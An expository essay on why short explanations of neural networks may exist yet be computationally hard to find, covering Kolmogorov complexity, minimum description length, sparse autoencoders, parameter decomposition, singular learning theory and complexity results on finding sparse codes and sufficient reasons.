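# Why short explanations of learned models can exist and still be hard to find

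## Description length, checking and search: what the question asks

A learned model is a function whose parameters come from training on data. Most learned models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data. Nobody picks the individual weights, so nobody knows in advance what computation they carry out. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the trained network.

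Much of that work rests on the hope that a large network has a small explanation, such as a rule, a short program, or a few units that account for most of its behavior. A short explanation has to exist, and someone has to be able to find it with available computers. A network can have an explanation a few lines long that no known method would extract from it in a reasonable time, and school arithmetic is enough to show how.

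### What gives an explanation a length

Suppose a network holds the number N = 8051 in its weights. It takes a whole number from 1 to N as input and outputs 1, or "fires", if the input is a divisor of N other than 1 and N. Otherwise it outputs 0. An engineer could build this network by hand, and the example does not assume that training would produce it. Suppose someone explains the network by saying "it fires on 83 and 97 only". How long is this explanation?

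The length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. If every explanation is a list of the inputs on which the network fires, we only need to write down the two numbers. Each fits in 7 bits, so the explanation takes 14 bits. If the format must allow any input up to 8051, each number needs 13 bits and the same explanation takes 26. In a richer language that has a word for "divisor of", we can state the rule by giving N, which takes 13 bits.

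Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model f, and measures g by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The classical invariance theorem limits how much this length depends on the programming language. A program for one universal machine also runs on another if an interpreter is put in front of it, so the two lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever g is. This difference hardly matters for an object of a million bits, but it can be much larger than a 14-bit explanation, so the lengths of small explanations are comparable only within one language agreed on beforehand.

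Asking how long an explanation must be also requires specifying the behaviour to explain. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which must match the model on a finite set of known inputs, from global ones, which must match it on every possible input. Researchers at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, instead study a network's average output over random inputs from a normal distribution. One of their algorithms estimates that average from the weights of a multilayer perceptron (a plain layered network), using less computation than running the network on samples. An explanation good enough to estimate the average may not help at all with a particular input.

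The length of an explanation also depends on how accurate it must be. Rao distinguishes expected error, the average disagreement between g and f over some distribution of inputs, from worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input. The two can differ greatly. For the divisor network, the explanation "it always outputs 0" is wrong on 2 inputs out of 8,051, so its expected error is about 0.025% if all inputs are equally likely, but its worst-case error is the maximum possible. Rao writes κ_f(δ) for the length in bits of the shortest explanation of f with error at most δ. For the divisor network, κ is very small if an average error of 0.1% is allowed, but an explanation with no error on any input must somehow identify 83 and 97. In both cases, κ is at most the length of the shortest program for f, because the model itself counts as an explanation with no error.

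### Four quantities

Once language, behaviour and accuracy are settled, an explanation has a length and three separate costs:

- its description length, the number of bits it takes to write down;
- the cost of using it, which is the computation needed to answer a question about the model with its help;
- the checking cost, which is the computation needed to confirm that it is correct;
- the search cost, which is the computation needed to find it, given some stated access to the model (the weights, say, or only the ability to run it).

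The literature makes similar distinctions. Adolfi and colleagues want short descriptions that also let people answer questions and plan interventions efficiently. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC divides its research plan into formalising what an explanation is, finding explanations, and checking whether a given behaviour happens because of a given explanation. ARC expects progress on formalising and checking, but sees finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is no simple argument that it should be tractable.

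For the divisor network, all four quantities are easy to work out. The explanation is 14 bits long, and using it means comparing an input with two numbers. Checking it takes one multiplication and two primality tests. The multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051, proves that both numbers are divisors. The primality tests prove that the only other divisors are 1 and 8051, because a product of two primes has no divisors besides 1, itself and those primes. Primality can be tested in time polynomial in the number of digits.

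Finding the explanation means factoring N. The simplest method is trial division, which here means reading 8051 off the weights and dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one divides it evenly. The first that does is 83, the twenty-third prime. Someone who could run the network but not read its weights would have to feed in numbers one at a time, up to 8,049 of them.

At this size every step is trivial, and the interest lies in how the costs grow. Let N have b bits and be the product of two primes of about equal size. The explanation then takes about b bits. Multiplication by the school method takes about b² elementary steps, and the primality tests stay polynomial too. Trial division has to run through candidates up to about 2^(b/2), which doubles with every two bits added to N. Better methods exist, and the best of them on ordinary computers, the general number field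 sieve, still takes longer than any polynomial in b. Nobody has published a polynomial-time classical algorithm for factoring, and nobody has proved that there is none. (Shor's algorithm does run in polynomial time, on a quantum computer.)

The factoring record is RSA-260, a number of 260 decimal digits (862 bits), which was factored in September 2026 after roughly 4,900 GPU-days of computing. A divisor network built around RSA-260 would have an explanation that fits in a short paragraph, and a laptop could check it within seconds. But until that month nobody could have written the explanation down, even with access to every weight of the network.

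The objection that the network already contains an explanation is correct. The rule "It fires on the divisors of 8051" takes 13 bits and requires no search once N is visible in the weights. The list of divisors differs from the rule in length by only one bit, but it is harder to find. Someone who asks which inputs the network fires on can read the answer directly from the list, but must still factor N if they have only the rule. Length alone therefore settles little about how useful an explanation is. Switching from the list's language to the rule's moves the computation from finding the explanation to using it, without eliminating it.

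### Kolmogorov complexity and two-part codes

The standard way to make "shortest description" precise is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal machine U, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

The definition puts no limit on how long the program may run, so K is uncomputable. Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), but confirming that no shorter one exists would require knowing what all the shorter programs eventually do, and some of them run forever with no sign that they will never stop.

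The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. This notation follows *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), a survey of how compression relates to learning. K^t(x) can be computed in principle by running every program up to a given length for t steps and checking whether any of them prints x. There are about 2^k programs of length up to k, so this method is infeasible for all but very small k.

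Kolmogorov announced that he would study the time-bounded quantity elsewhere but never published on it again, according to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a history of this part of his work. In the 1970s Charles Bennett pointed out that a string can have small K and large K^t. This can happen because, as *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains, the shortest program for x may need a very long time to produce it, while a longer one, in the extreme case just "print x", finishes almost immediately. We therefore can't tell from a description's length alone how long it will take to use.

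Both measures have a conditional form, K(x | y) and K^t(x | y), for the shortest program that prints x when it gets y as an input. With this the divisor network fits into the theory. Let x be the pair of prime factors and y the number N. Then K(x | y) is a small constant however large N becomes, because the program "try every divisor" has a fixed length. Put a polynomial limit on the running time, and every program anyone knows has to carry a good part of one factor inside it. The bits that the clock makes necessary stand in for a search the program has no time to do. (Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so that a program pays for both.)

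Exact programs are often too much to ask, because a good explanation may leave some details over. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978, deals with this by a two-part code. To describe data D, first write down a hypothesis H and then write down whatever H fails to predict. The total is

L(H) + L(D given H),

and the best hypothesis is the one that makes the total smallest. In machine learning D is usually the training data and H the model. For explaining a model that already exists, D is the model's own behaviour and H is the explanation.

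If D is the 8,051 outputs of the divisor network, encoding it without a hypothesis takes 8,051 bits, one per output. If H is "the network fires on exactly two inputs", the second part has to identify one pair out of 8051 × 8050 / 2, about 32 million, which takes 25 bits. If H is "the network fires on 83 and 97 only", the first part takes 14 bits in the seven-digit format and the second takes none. The apparent saving of 11 bits comes from the format, which can only encode numbers below 128 and so could not describe a network that fired on 83 and 4,000.

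Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) make the same point about neural networks in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. The first part of their two-part code is −log₂ α(h), where α is a prior that assigns a probability to each possible setting h of the weights. The prior can be chosen almost freely, and it determines which networks count as simple. They prove that some codes are universal, meaning that no other two-part code is shorter by more than a constant on any dataset. Finding the exact minimum of a universal code is uncomputable, and even computable approximations still have to be minimized by search. For one algorithmic task, they built a low-complexity network by hand that ranked better under their measure, but standard training from random weights did not find such a solution.

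### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length n of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps rather than 2^n. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a machine can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

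The question "Does N have a divisor between 2 and k?" is in NP because a divisor in that range proves the answer is yes and can be checked quickly. Few people think the problem is NP-hard. A search can therefore be infeasible in practice without being one of the hardest problems in NP.

The search for a short program has the same structure. Given a string x, a length s and a time limit t, does some program of at most s bits print x within t steps? This problem is called MINKT, and it is in NP because a proposed program can be checked by running it. Goldberg and colleagues report that MINKT is not in P if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them. Whether MINKT is NP-complete (in NP and also NP-hard) is open. A learner needs the program itself, but their survey notes that an algorithm that decides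 whether a short program exists does not automatically produce one.

Some questions about explanations have no quick check even for a "yes" answer. One example is whether a network has a part, with at most u units, that gives the same output as the whole network on every possible input. Each candidate part is short to describe, but confirming one means ruling out a disagreement on any input, which is itself a hard problem. Questions of the form "is there a candidate such that for all inputs…", which put one search inside another, make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Adolfi and colleagues place several natural questions about circuits at this level.

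### A guess that nobody can check

With the divisor network the checking was cheap and the search was expensive. A second network reverses this.

A network can encode a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", where each variable is true or false and every clause must hold. The network has one hidden unit per clause, which fires when that clause holds, and one output unit, which fires when all the hidden units do. It therefore outputs 1 exactly on the assignments that satisfy the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network has a one-line explanation: it always outputs 0.

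The smallest interesting case has two variables and the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". Each of the four possible assignments breaks exactly one clause, and checking them all takes four evaluations of the network. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 assignments. A single assignment on which the network fires is enough to refute the explanation if it is wrong, but there may be no short proof if it is right. Some unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs. If all of them did, "no" answers to NP problems would be as easy to verify as "yes" answers, which most complexity theorists doubt.

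Guessing the explanation can be very easy. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider random formulas with n variables and 1000n clauses of three variables each. A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^n × (7/8)^(1000n), or roughly (2 × 10^−58)^n. Always answering "unsatisfiable" is therefore right almost every time. But it remains open whether an efficient algorithm can avoid ever being wrong on such formulas while outputting "don't know" on only a small share of them. A conjecture of Uriel Feige implies that no such algorithm exists.

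How much work the check takes again depends on the standard of accuracy. If a small average error is acceptable, running the network on 7,000 random inputs is enough. If the network fires on more than 0.1% of all inputs, the chance of seeing no firing in 7,000 tries is below one in a thousand. But the same test cannot distinguish an unsatisfiable formula from one with a single satisfying assignment among 10^90, which is the only distinction that matters to someone worried about a single bad input. Where checking is this hard, a search can quickly produce the right explanation without anyone being able to know that it is right.

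### Hard for some inputs, hard for typical ones

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm solves an NP-hard problem on every input, but almost all inputs may still be easy. Factoring also has easy inputs, such as 8051, which can be factored without trial division. The first square above it is 90² = 8100, and the difference is 49 = 7², so 8051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. This method is fast here because the two factors are close together. Cryptographers avoid such numbers and choose large random primes because they need average-case hardness, which means difficulty on typical inputs from a stated distribution.

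Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis for interpretability by arguing that too little is known about the problems to justify further assumptions. This is a fair starting point. They also suggest that experiments support treating the worst case as a lower bound on real-world difficulty. That seems too strong, because the experiments they cite show current heuristics failing, and a heuristic can fail on an easy problem.

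One of the main open questions in the field is whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for NP. In the closest result so far, Shuichi Hirahara showed that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy were easy on average, each would have a worst-case algorithm running in time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is far from polynomial. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, show that closing this gap for the hierarchy is equivalent to a statement about estimating time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, and that a large family of standard proof techniques cannot establish it.

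Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average, for any polynomial time bound t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm fails to compute K^t on at least a 1/p(n) share of the n-bit strings. One direction of the proof uses a function that takes a length ℓ and a program, runs the first ℓ bits of the program for t steps, and returns ℓ and the output. Inverting it on ℓ and x means finding a program of length ℓ that prints x within t steps. Anyone who could do this reliably could try every ℓ, keep the smallest that works, and so compute K^t(x) for most x. So if K^t is hard on average, the function is hard to invert.

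That theorem concerns strings drawn uniformly at random, and nearly all strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Guessing that K^t(x) is about n is therefore almost always nearly right, much like guessing "unsatisfiable" above. Trained networks are very different from uniformly random strings, and the theorem does not settle how hard it is to explain trained networks.

Researchers disagree about whether description length, checking or search matters most. Some think the best explanation of a model is its shortest accurate description, so the main task is to choose a good code and minimise the total length. Others, who draw much of their theory from Adolfi and colleagues, think short descriptions may well exist and the obstacle is the computation needed to find them. ARC has pursued a third idea, that an explanation could be learned alongside the model during training, so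 nobody would need to search the finished network from scratch.

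## The view that the best explanation is the shortest description

The case for treating interpretability as compression starts from a counting argument. If a model's behaviour is a table of n yes-or-no outputs, there are 2^n possible tables, but any fixed language has fewer than 2^(n−49) descriptions of n − 50 bits or less. So fewer than one table in 500 trillion has a description at least 50 bits shorter than itself. If someone finds such a description in a language they chose before looking at the model, luck is a poor explanation, and the description has captured some regularity in the table.

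Length also puts very different explanations on a common scale. A 5,000-bit circuit diagram that leaves 3,000 bits of errors to correct beats a 200-bit slogan that leaves 9,000, because its total is 8,000 bits rather than 9,200. People could instead rate which explanation they understand better, but their ratings are slow to collect and a training algorithm cannot optimise them directly.

Anyone who accepts this argument must still choose what to compress. Two networks can produce the same output for every input by different computations, so a short description of the outputs may reveal nothing about how either network computes them. Researchers have therefore tried compressing a network's activations, the parts of its weights that matter for a given input, and the weights as a whole. These choices give quite different description lengths.

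### Counting bits in activations

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer of a network outputs for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active features, written L₀.

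Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a way to send activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once, and then for each vector says which features are active and how strongly. With D features in the dictionary and B bits per value, a vector costs at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits.

With a dictionary of 16,384 (2^14) features, each active feature takes 14 bits for its index and 8 for its value, so a vector with 50 active features takes 50 × 22 = 1,100 bits. Sending the vector's 768 coordinates directly at 8 bits each would take 6,144 bits. The order of the 50 indices carries no information, so a sparse code that drops the order would save about 214 more bits.

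The dictionary holds 16,384 × 768 numbers, or about 101 million bits at 8 bits each. Using it saves 5,044 bits per vector, so the total saving matches the dictionary's size after about 20,000 vectors. Researchers train autoencoders for language models on many millions of vectors, so Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the count.

The remaining error takes many more bits to send. Suppose the 50 features account for 93% of the variance in the activations, and the sender also transmits corrections that restore the original 8-bit precision for the friend. The corrections have 7% of the original variance, so if the error is spread evenly, each corrected coordinate takes ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.92, fewer bits than the raw coordinate did. Over 768 coordinates this saves 1,473 bits. The sparse code uses 1,100 bits, so the net saving is 373 bits out of 6,144, about 6%. The sender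 must now transmit about 270,000 activation vectors before the total saving equals the number of bits needed to send the dictionary.

If explaining 93% of the variance is enough, the corrections can be skipped, but then the dense code should be allowed the same error. If the coordinates behave like independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, information theory implies that a dense code with 7% error needs the same 1,473 bits. The 1,100 bits should therefore be compared with about 1,500, or fewer if the coordinates are correlated, rather than with 6,144.

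The published example has the same problem. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that an autoencoder on layer 8 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses 1,405 bits per token, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value. The raw coordinates use 5,376 bits per token at the same 7 bits per value. They call the comparison "slightly unfair" because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance. By the calculation above, most of the fourfold advantage comes from that difference in accuracy.

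They also give a figure for the sparse extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that exactly one feature is active at a time. They report 13,993 bits, but their formula gives 2,006. The index takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits and the value takes 7, and multiplying the two instead of adding them gives 13,993. The corrected figure is well below the 5,376 bits of the dense code. This dictionary is still useless as an explanation, because it has 50,257^128 entries. The simplified count omits the bits needed to describe those entries, and no dataset could be large enough for the shorter codes to make up for them.

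Counting bits improves on counting active features. In large dictionaries, training often replaces a general feature with many narrow ones, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a small case of this "feature splitting" with two yes-or-no features, A and B. The autoencoder can store just A and B, or three mutually exclusive features: "A only", "B only" and "both". The second option always has fewer active features on average.

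Using a third feature for A and B together shortens the code only if they occur together often enough. If each occurs 10% of the time, independently, storing two features takes 0.938 bits per vector and storing three takes 0.954, so splitting makes the code longer. If each still occurs 10% of the time but they occur together 8% of the time, storing three takes 0.685 bits, so splitting makes the code shorter. A sparsity penalty would favor splitting in both cases.

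In one experiment, researchers trained autoencoders on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They varied the dictionary size and sparsity but kept the reconstruction error at 0.015, then rounded the active values to about 5 bits and computed the description length. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small fragments of digits, while very wide ones learned features close to whole digits from the dataset. The dictionary with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but the experiment used one small dataset, and the researchers judged strokes to be the meaningful unit by looking at the pictures.

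The method also deliberately forgoes some compression. Ayonrinde and colleagues require "independent additivity", meaning a person can understand each feature separately and add the explanations up. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* acknowledges that powerful nonlinear autoencoders might produce shorter codes, but excludes them because their features would stay entangled. So even here the best explanation is only the shortest among those that people can read. The method uses description length to choose among autoencoders that are already trained, and each candidate requires a full training run.

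### Counting the weights in use

A short code for a network's activations can leave out how the network computed them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) instead split the weights into components that add up to the original network. They look for simple components, only a few of which are needed for each input.

They measure simplicity by rank. A 768 × 768 matrix contains 589,824 numbers, but a rank-one matrix of that size can be written with only 1,536 because it is the product of a column and a row. A matrix of rank r takes about r times as many. For each input, they want to minimise the sum of the ranks of the active components, which stands in for the description's length in bits. Because rank changes in jumps and training needs smooth quantities, they penalise a function of the matrices' singular values instead.

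Determining exactly which components are active would require running the network with every possible combination of components removed, or about 10^30 runs for 100 components. Braun and colleagues instead estimate each component's importance from gradients, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train these to reproduce the network's output. They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread each function over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three with a small error.

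*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the gradient estimates with random partial removals. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then applied that method to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It recovered the expected two-step circuit of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The paper also notes that the true mechanism is hard to establish even in a toy transformer. Most of its evidence comes from removing parts and observing the output.

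Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of those 9,972 pieces (2.1%) matter at any one token position.

Naming 205 pieces out of 9,972 takes about 205 × 13.3 ≈ 2,700 bits. A full description must also include the pieces themselves, each of which consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. All 9,972 pieces together hold between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they replace hold 28 million. The decomposition may not shorten the description of the whole network, but it does shorten the description of what the network does at a single position, where the 205 active pieces hold about 1% to 3% as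 many numbers as the full matrices.

That shorter account loses accuracy. The original model's average loss in predicting the next token is 2.71. With only the pieces that have any importance switched on, the loss is 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. When each method used its standard training objective, this one lost less accuracy than transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for a network's layers, at the same number of active pieces. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues matched the objectives.

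Measuring description length per input can also favor a useless explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues construct one that has a separate component for every training input. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own input and is declared the only active one there. Every input then has a very short description, but the explanation is a lookup table. Counting the dictionary's length as well would rule it out, since the table grows with the data. Bushnaq and colleagues instead require that the output be preserved when any combination of supposedly inactive components is switched back on, fully or partly. The lookup table fails this test because the components made for other inputs would corrupt the output.

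Nobody can test every combination, so an optimiser searches for the most damaging ones. The KL divergence between the resulting output and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they agree. Some of this divergence may be harmless, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many inactive parts that would never line up in practice. But Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, and they think a better decomposition could achieve substantially more.

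Finding the active pieces also takes a lot of computing. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts which pieces matter has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This network is part of the search for a description. A description-length count rightly leaves it out, because the recipient does not need the network to use the description.

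Bushnaq and colleagues do use an argument about bits to motivate a penalty in their loss function. The same error does more total damage in a piece that is used often than in one that is used rarely, so common pieces need higher precision. If damage grows with the square of the error, a piece used 1,024 times as often needs about 5 more bits per number. This supports a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use, which encourages the method to split pieces that do two unrelated jobs. They say they chose the penalty's exact form largely by trial and error.

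More importantly for the compression view, they also concede that minimising the length of the weights used on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for minimising the length of the computation performed with them. The weights in a short list can interact through the network's nonlinear units in simple or very complicated ways, and counting the weights does not distinguish these cases. They say the field has no principled general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

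### Counting what the reader has to learn

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, May 2026) describes a model as a wiring diagram whose boxes each carry out a function. The representation complexity is the number of bits for the wiring plus the bits for each box. The theory adds to this the interpretation complexity, which is the number of bits needed to translate the boxes into terms a person understands. The paper proves that the sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation, because anyone who has the diagram and the translation can write the explanation out.

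On this view, a new decomposition is an improvement if it shortens the description by more than it lengthens the translation into terms the reader understands. Suppose someone replaces a 10,000-bit layer with a diagram that has 1,000 bits of wiring and 6,000 bits of simpler boxes, which saves 3,000 bits. If the new boxes are so unfamiliar that translating them takes 4,000 more bits than before, the explanation has become worse. Researchers can measure the length of the description for a chosen code, but the length of the translation depends on who is reading.

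Gauderis and colleagues avoid this with a code that gives shorter descriptions to models people find easier to interpret. Under such a code, any compression improves the explanation, but this follows almost immediately from how they define the code. Whether anyone can build one is an empirical question. Their hope that someone can rests on a conjecture called explanatory optimism, which holds that the important behaviour of a capable model is mostly understandable to humans. They say their theorems do not depend on this conjecture.

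Gauderis and colleagues give a weaker argument that the search is feasible. They cite a result that every efficiently computable function breaks down into a polynomial number of small parts, and conclude that the diagram will stay manageable. The result shows that a diagram of reasonable size exists but gives no way to find one, and the trained network is already a diagram of polynomial size. They acknowledge a related limitation, that standard complexity measures assume a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader can factor any N, so "it fires on the divisors of N" is as good to them as the list of divisors.

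### Compressibility and the shape of the loss

The compression view also has support from a theory that does not start from explanations at all. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies how much of the space of possible weights gives nearly the best loss. Let V(ε) be the fraction of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε and up to logarithmic factors, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Picking out one acceptable setting then takes about

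log₂(1/V(ε)) ≈ λ log₂(1/ε) bits.

A small λ means a large region of good weights and a short description. In a regular statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in neural networks it can be far smaller, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

Two models with the same number of parameters can need different numbers of bits to describe. Suppose each has two weights, a and b, that range from −1 to 1, and a loss of up to one millionth is acceptable. If the loss is a² + b², the acceptable settings form a tiny disc that covers about 1 part in 1.3 million of the square, so specifying one takes about 20 bits. If the loss is a²b², either weight can take any value as long as the other is close enough to zero. The acceptable settings then form a cross that covers about 1 part in 126 of the square, so specifying one takes about 7 bits. λ is 1 for the first model and ½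 for the second.

A simple code achieves these lengths. Sender and receiver share a long list of random weight settings, and the sender transmits the position of the first acceptable one. Finding it takes about 126 attempts for the cross and 1.3 million for the disc. For a network whose description takes 1,000 bits, it would take about 2^1000. The volume of good weights therefore guarantees that a short description exists, but doesn't provide a feasible way to find it. Practical compressors have to exploit particular kinds of slack, such as weights that tolerate coarse rounding.

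In October 2025, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested the connection in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes. They estimated the learning coefficient around the trained weights and compared it with how far they could compress the models, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits or by replacing matrices with low-rank products. The two were closely correlated, and for some compression methods the relationship was linear. This is good evidence that the geometry of the loss is related to how compressible a model is. However, the compressed model is still a set of weights, and storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 doesn't make the network easier to understand.

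### Whether anyone can find the shortest code

All these methods report the length of the description that an optimiser found, and the main criticism of the compression view is that this may be far from the shortest possible length. For sparse codes, a theorem supports this criticism. Natarajan (1995) proved in *Sparse Approximate Solutions to Linear Systems* that finding the code with the fewest active features is NP-hard in general, even when the dictionary is known.

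Finding the sparsest code is at least as hard as the following NP-complete problem. Given 3m items and a collection of triples of them, decide whether some m of the triples cover every item exactly once. To turn this into a coding problem, we make each triple a dictionary feature with a 1 at its three items and 0 elsewhere, and we encode the vector that has a 1 everywhere. Missing an item causes an error of 1 at that coordinate, so if the tolerance is below 1, the active features must cover every item. Since each feature covers three items, m features can cover all 3m only if they don't overlap. A code with m active features therefore exists exactly when the triples problem has a solution, and anyone who could always find the sparsest code quickly could also solve the triples problem quickly.

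A sparse autoencoder chooses its active features with a matrix multiplication and a threshold, which is very little computation for such a problem. Its 1,100-bit description is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. Comparing such bounds for two dictionaries doesn't show which allows shorter codes, since the difference may come from how well each encoder works.

The standard reply is that sparse coding is easy when the features are sufficiently different from one another. Scale every feature to length 1, and let μ be the largest inner product between any two of them, ignoring sign. If a vector has an exact code with fewer than

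(1 + 1/μ) / 2

active features, that code is the sparsest one, and well-known polynomial-time algorithms find it. Donoho and Elad, Tropp, and others proved results of this kind in the early 2000s.

Dictionaries of the size used for language models do not meet this condition. When 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, some of them have to overlap, and even the best possible arrangement has μ of at least 0.035. The guarantee then covers at most 14 active features, while the example has 50. For the GPT-2 dictionary the limit is also 14, and that autoencoder uses 65. Real dictionaries are probably much worse than the best arrangement. If two features for the letter P have an inner product of 0.9, the guarantee covers only one active feature. (Confusing two near-duplicates may hardly change the length of the code, but it does change which explanation the code gives.)

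Stronger results exist for random dictionaries. For these, recovery usually works if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k ln(D/k), where k is the number of active features. With k = 50 and D = 16,384, that expression is about 290, so 768 dimensions could well be enough. But a learned dictionary is not random, and Tillmann and Pfetsch showed in 2014 that it is NP-hard to test whether a particular dictionary has the restricted isometry property, on which the strongest of these guarantees depends. The activations are also not exactly sparse, as the missing 7% of the variance shows.

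The dictionary also has to be learned. Arora, Ge and Moitra proved in 2014 that an efficient algorithm can learn an unknown dictionary from examples if its features overlap little and the sets of active features are close to random. In language these sets are far from random, because a text that activates a feature for birds will usually activate one for animals too. None of this proves that real dictionaries are hard to find, since Natarajan's theorem concerns the worst case and the known guarantees don't cover the cases that interpretability researchers care about.

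The evidence from parameter decomposition is experimental. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces. In all four runs, between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces were active at least once per million tokens, and accuracy was about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their available features. The decomposition results would be consistent across runs if the optimiser had found the network's real parts, but they might also be consistent because all four runs used the same optimiser and shared its bias.

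## The view that search is the obstacle

By Natarajan's theorem, the sparsest code for an activation vector can be hard to find even when the dictionary is known. Some researchers suspect that small explanations of neural networks exist but usually take more computation to find than anyone has. They base this on theorems about specific kinds of explanation.

### Explaining a decision by its inputs

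Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant's five yes-or-no answers the weights 5, 4, 3, 1 and 1, and approves the loan if the weights of the "yes" answers add up to at least 7. An applicant who answers "yes" to everything scores 14 and is approved. The first two answers guarantee the approval because they contribute 9, and no single answer is enough, so these two form a minimum sufficient reason for the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the model's output however the other inputs change, and a minimum one contains as few values as possible.

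*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to find such reasons in different kinds of model. The task is easy for the bank's model, which is a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. An algorithm can sort the inputs by how much each contributes to the decision, then take them from the top until the remaining inputs cannot change the decision.

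A decision tree applies one test at a time and branches on the result. Checking a proposed reason is easy here too, by following every branch compatible with the fixed values and seeing whether they all end in the same output. But deciding whether a reason with at most k values exists is NP-complete. The smallest explanations are therefore hard to find even for decision trees, which people often cite as models that anyone can read.

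For networks with hidden layers, checking a reason is also hard. If the earlier network built from a logical formula outputs 0 on some input, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Checking is therefore coNP-complete (coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs). Finding a smallest reason requires searching as well as checking, and Barceló and colleagues prove that it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

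*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement that the output never changes. It requires only that the output stays the same with probability at least δ when a chosen set of inputs is fixed and the rest are random. Deciding whether a set of at most k inputs achieves this is even harder in theory (complete for a class called NP^PP), because checking a candidate exactly means counting the inputs on which the output changes. Sampling makes the check fast if every candidate either reaches δ or misses it by a clear margin. The search remains hard even then, because unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest than the trivial set of all inputs.

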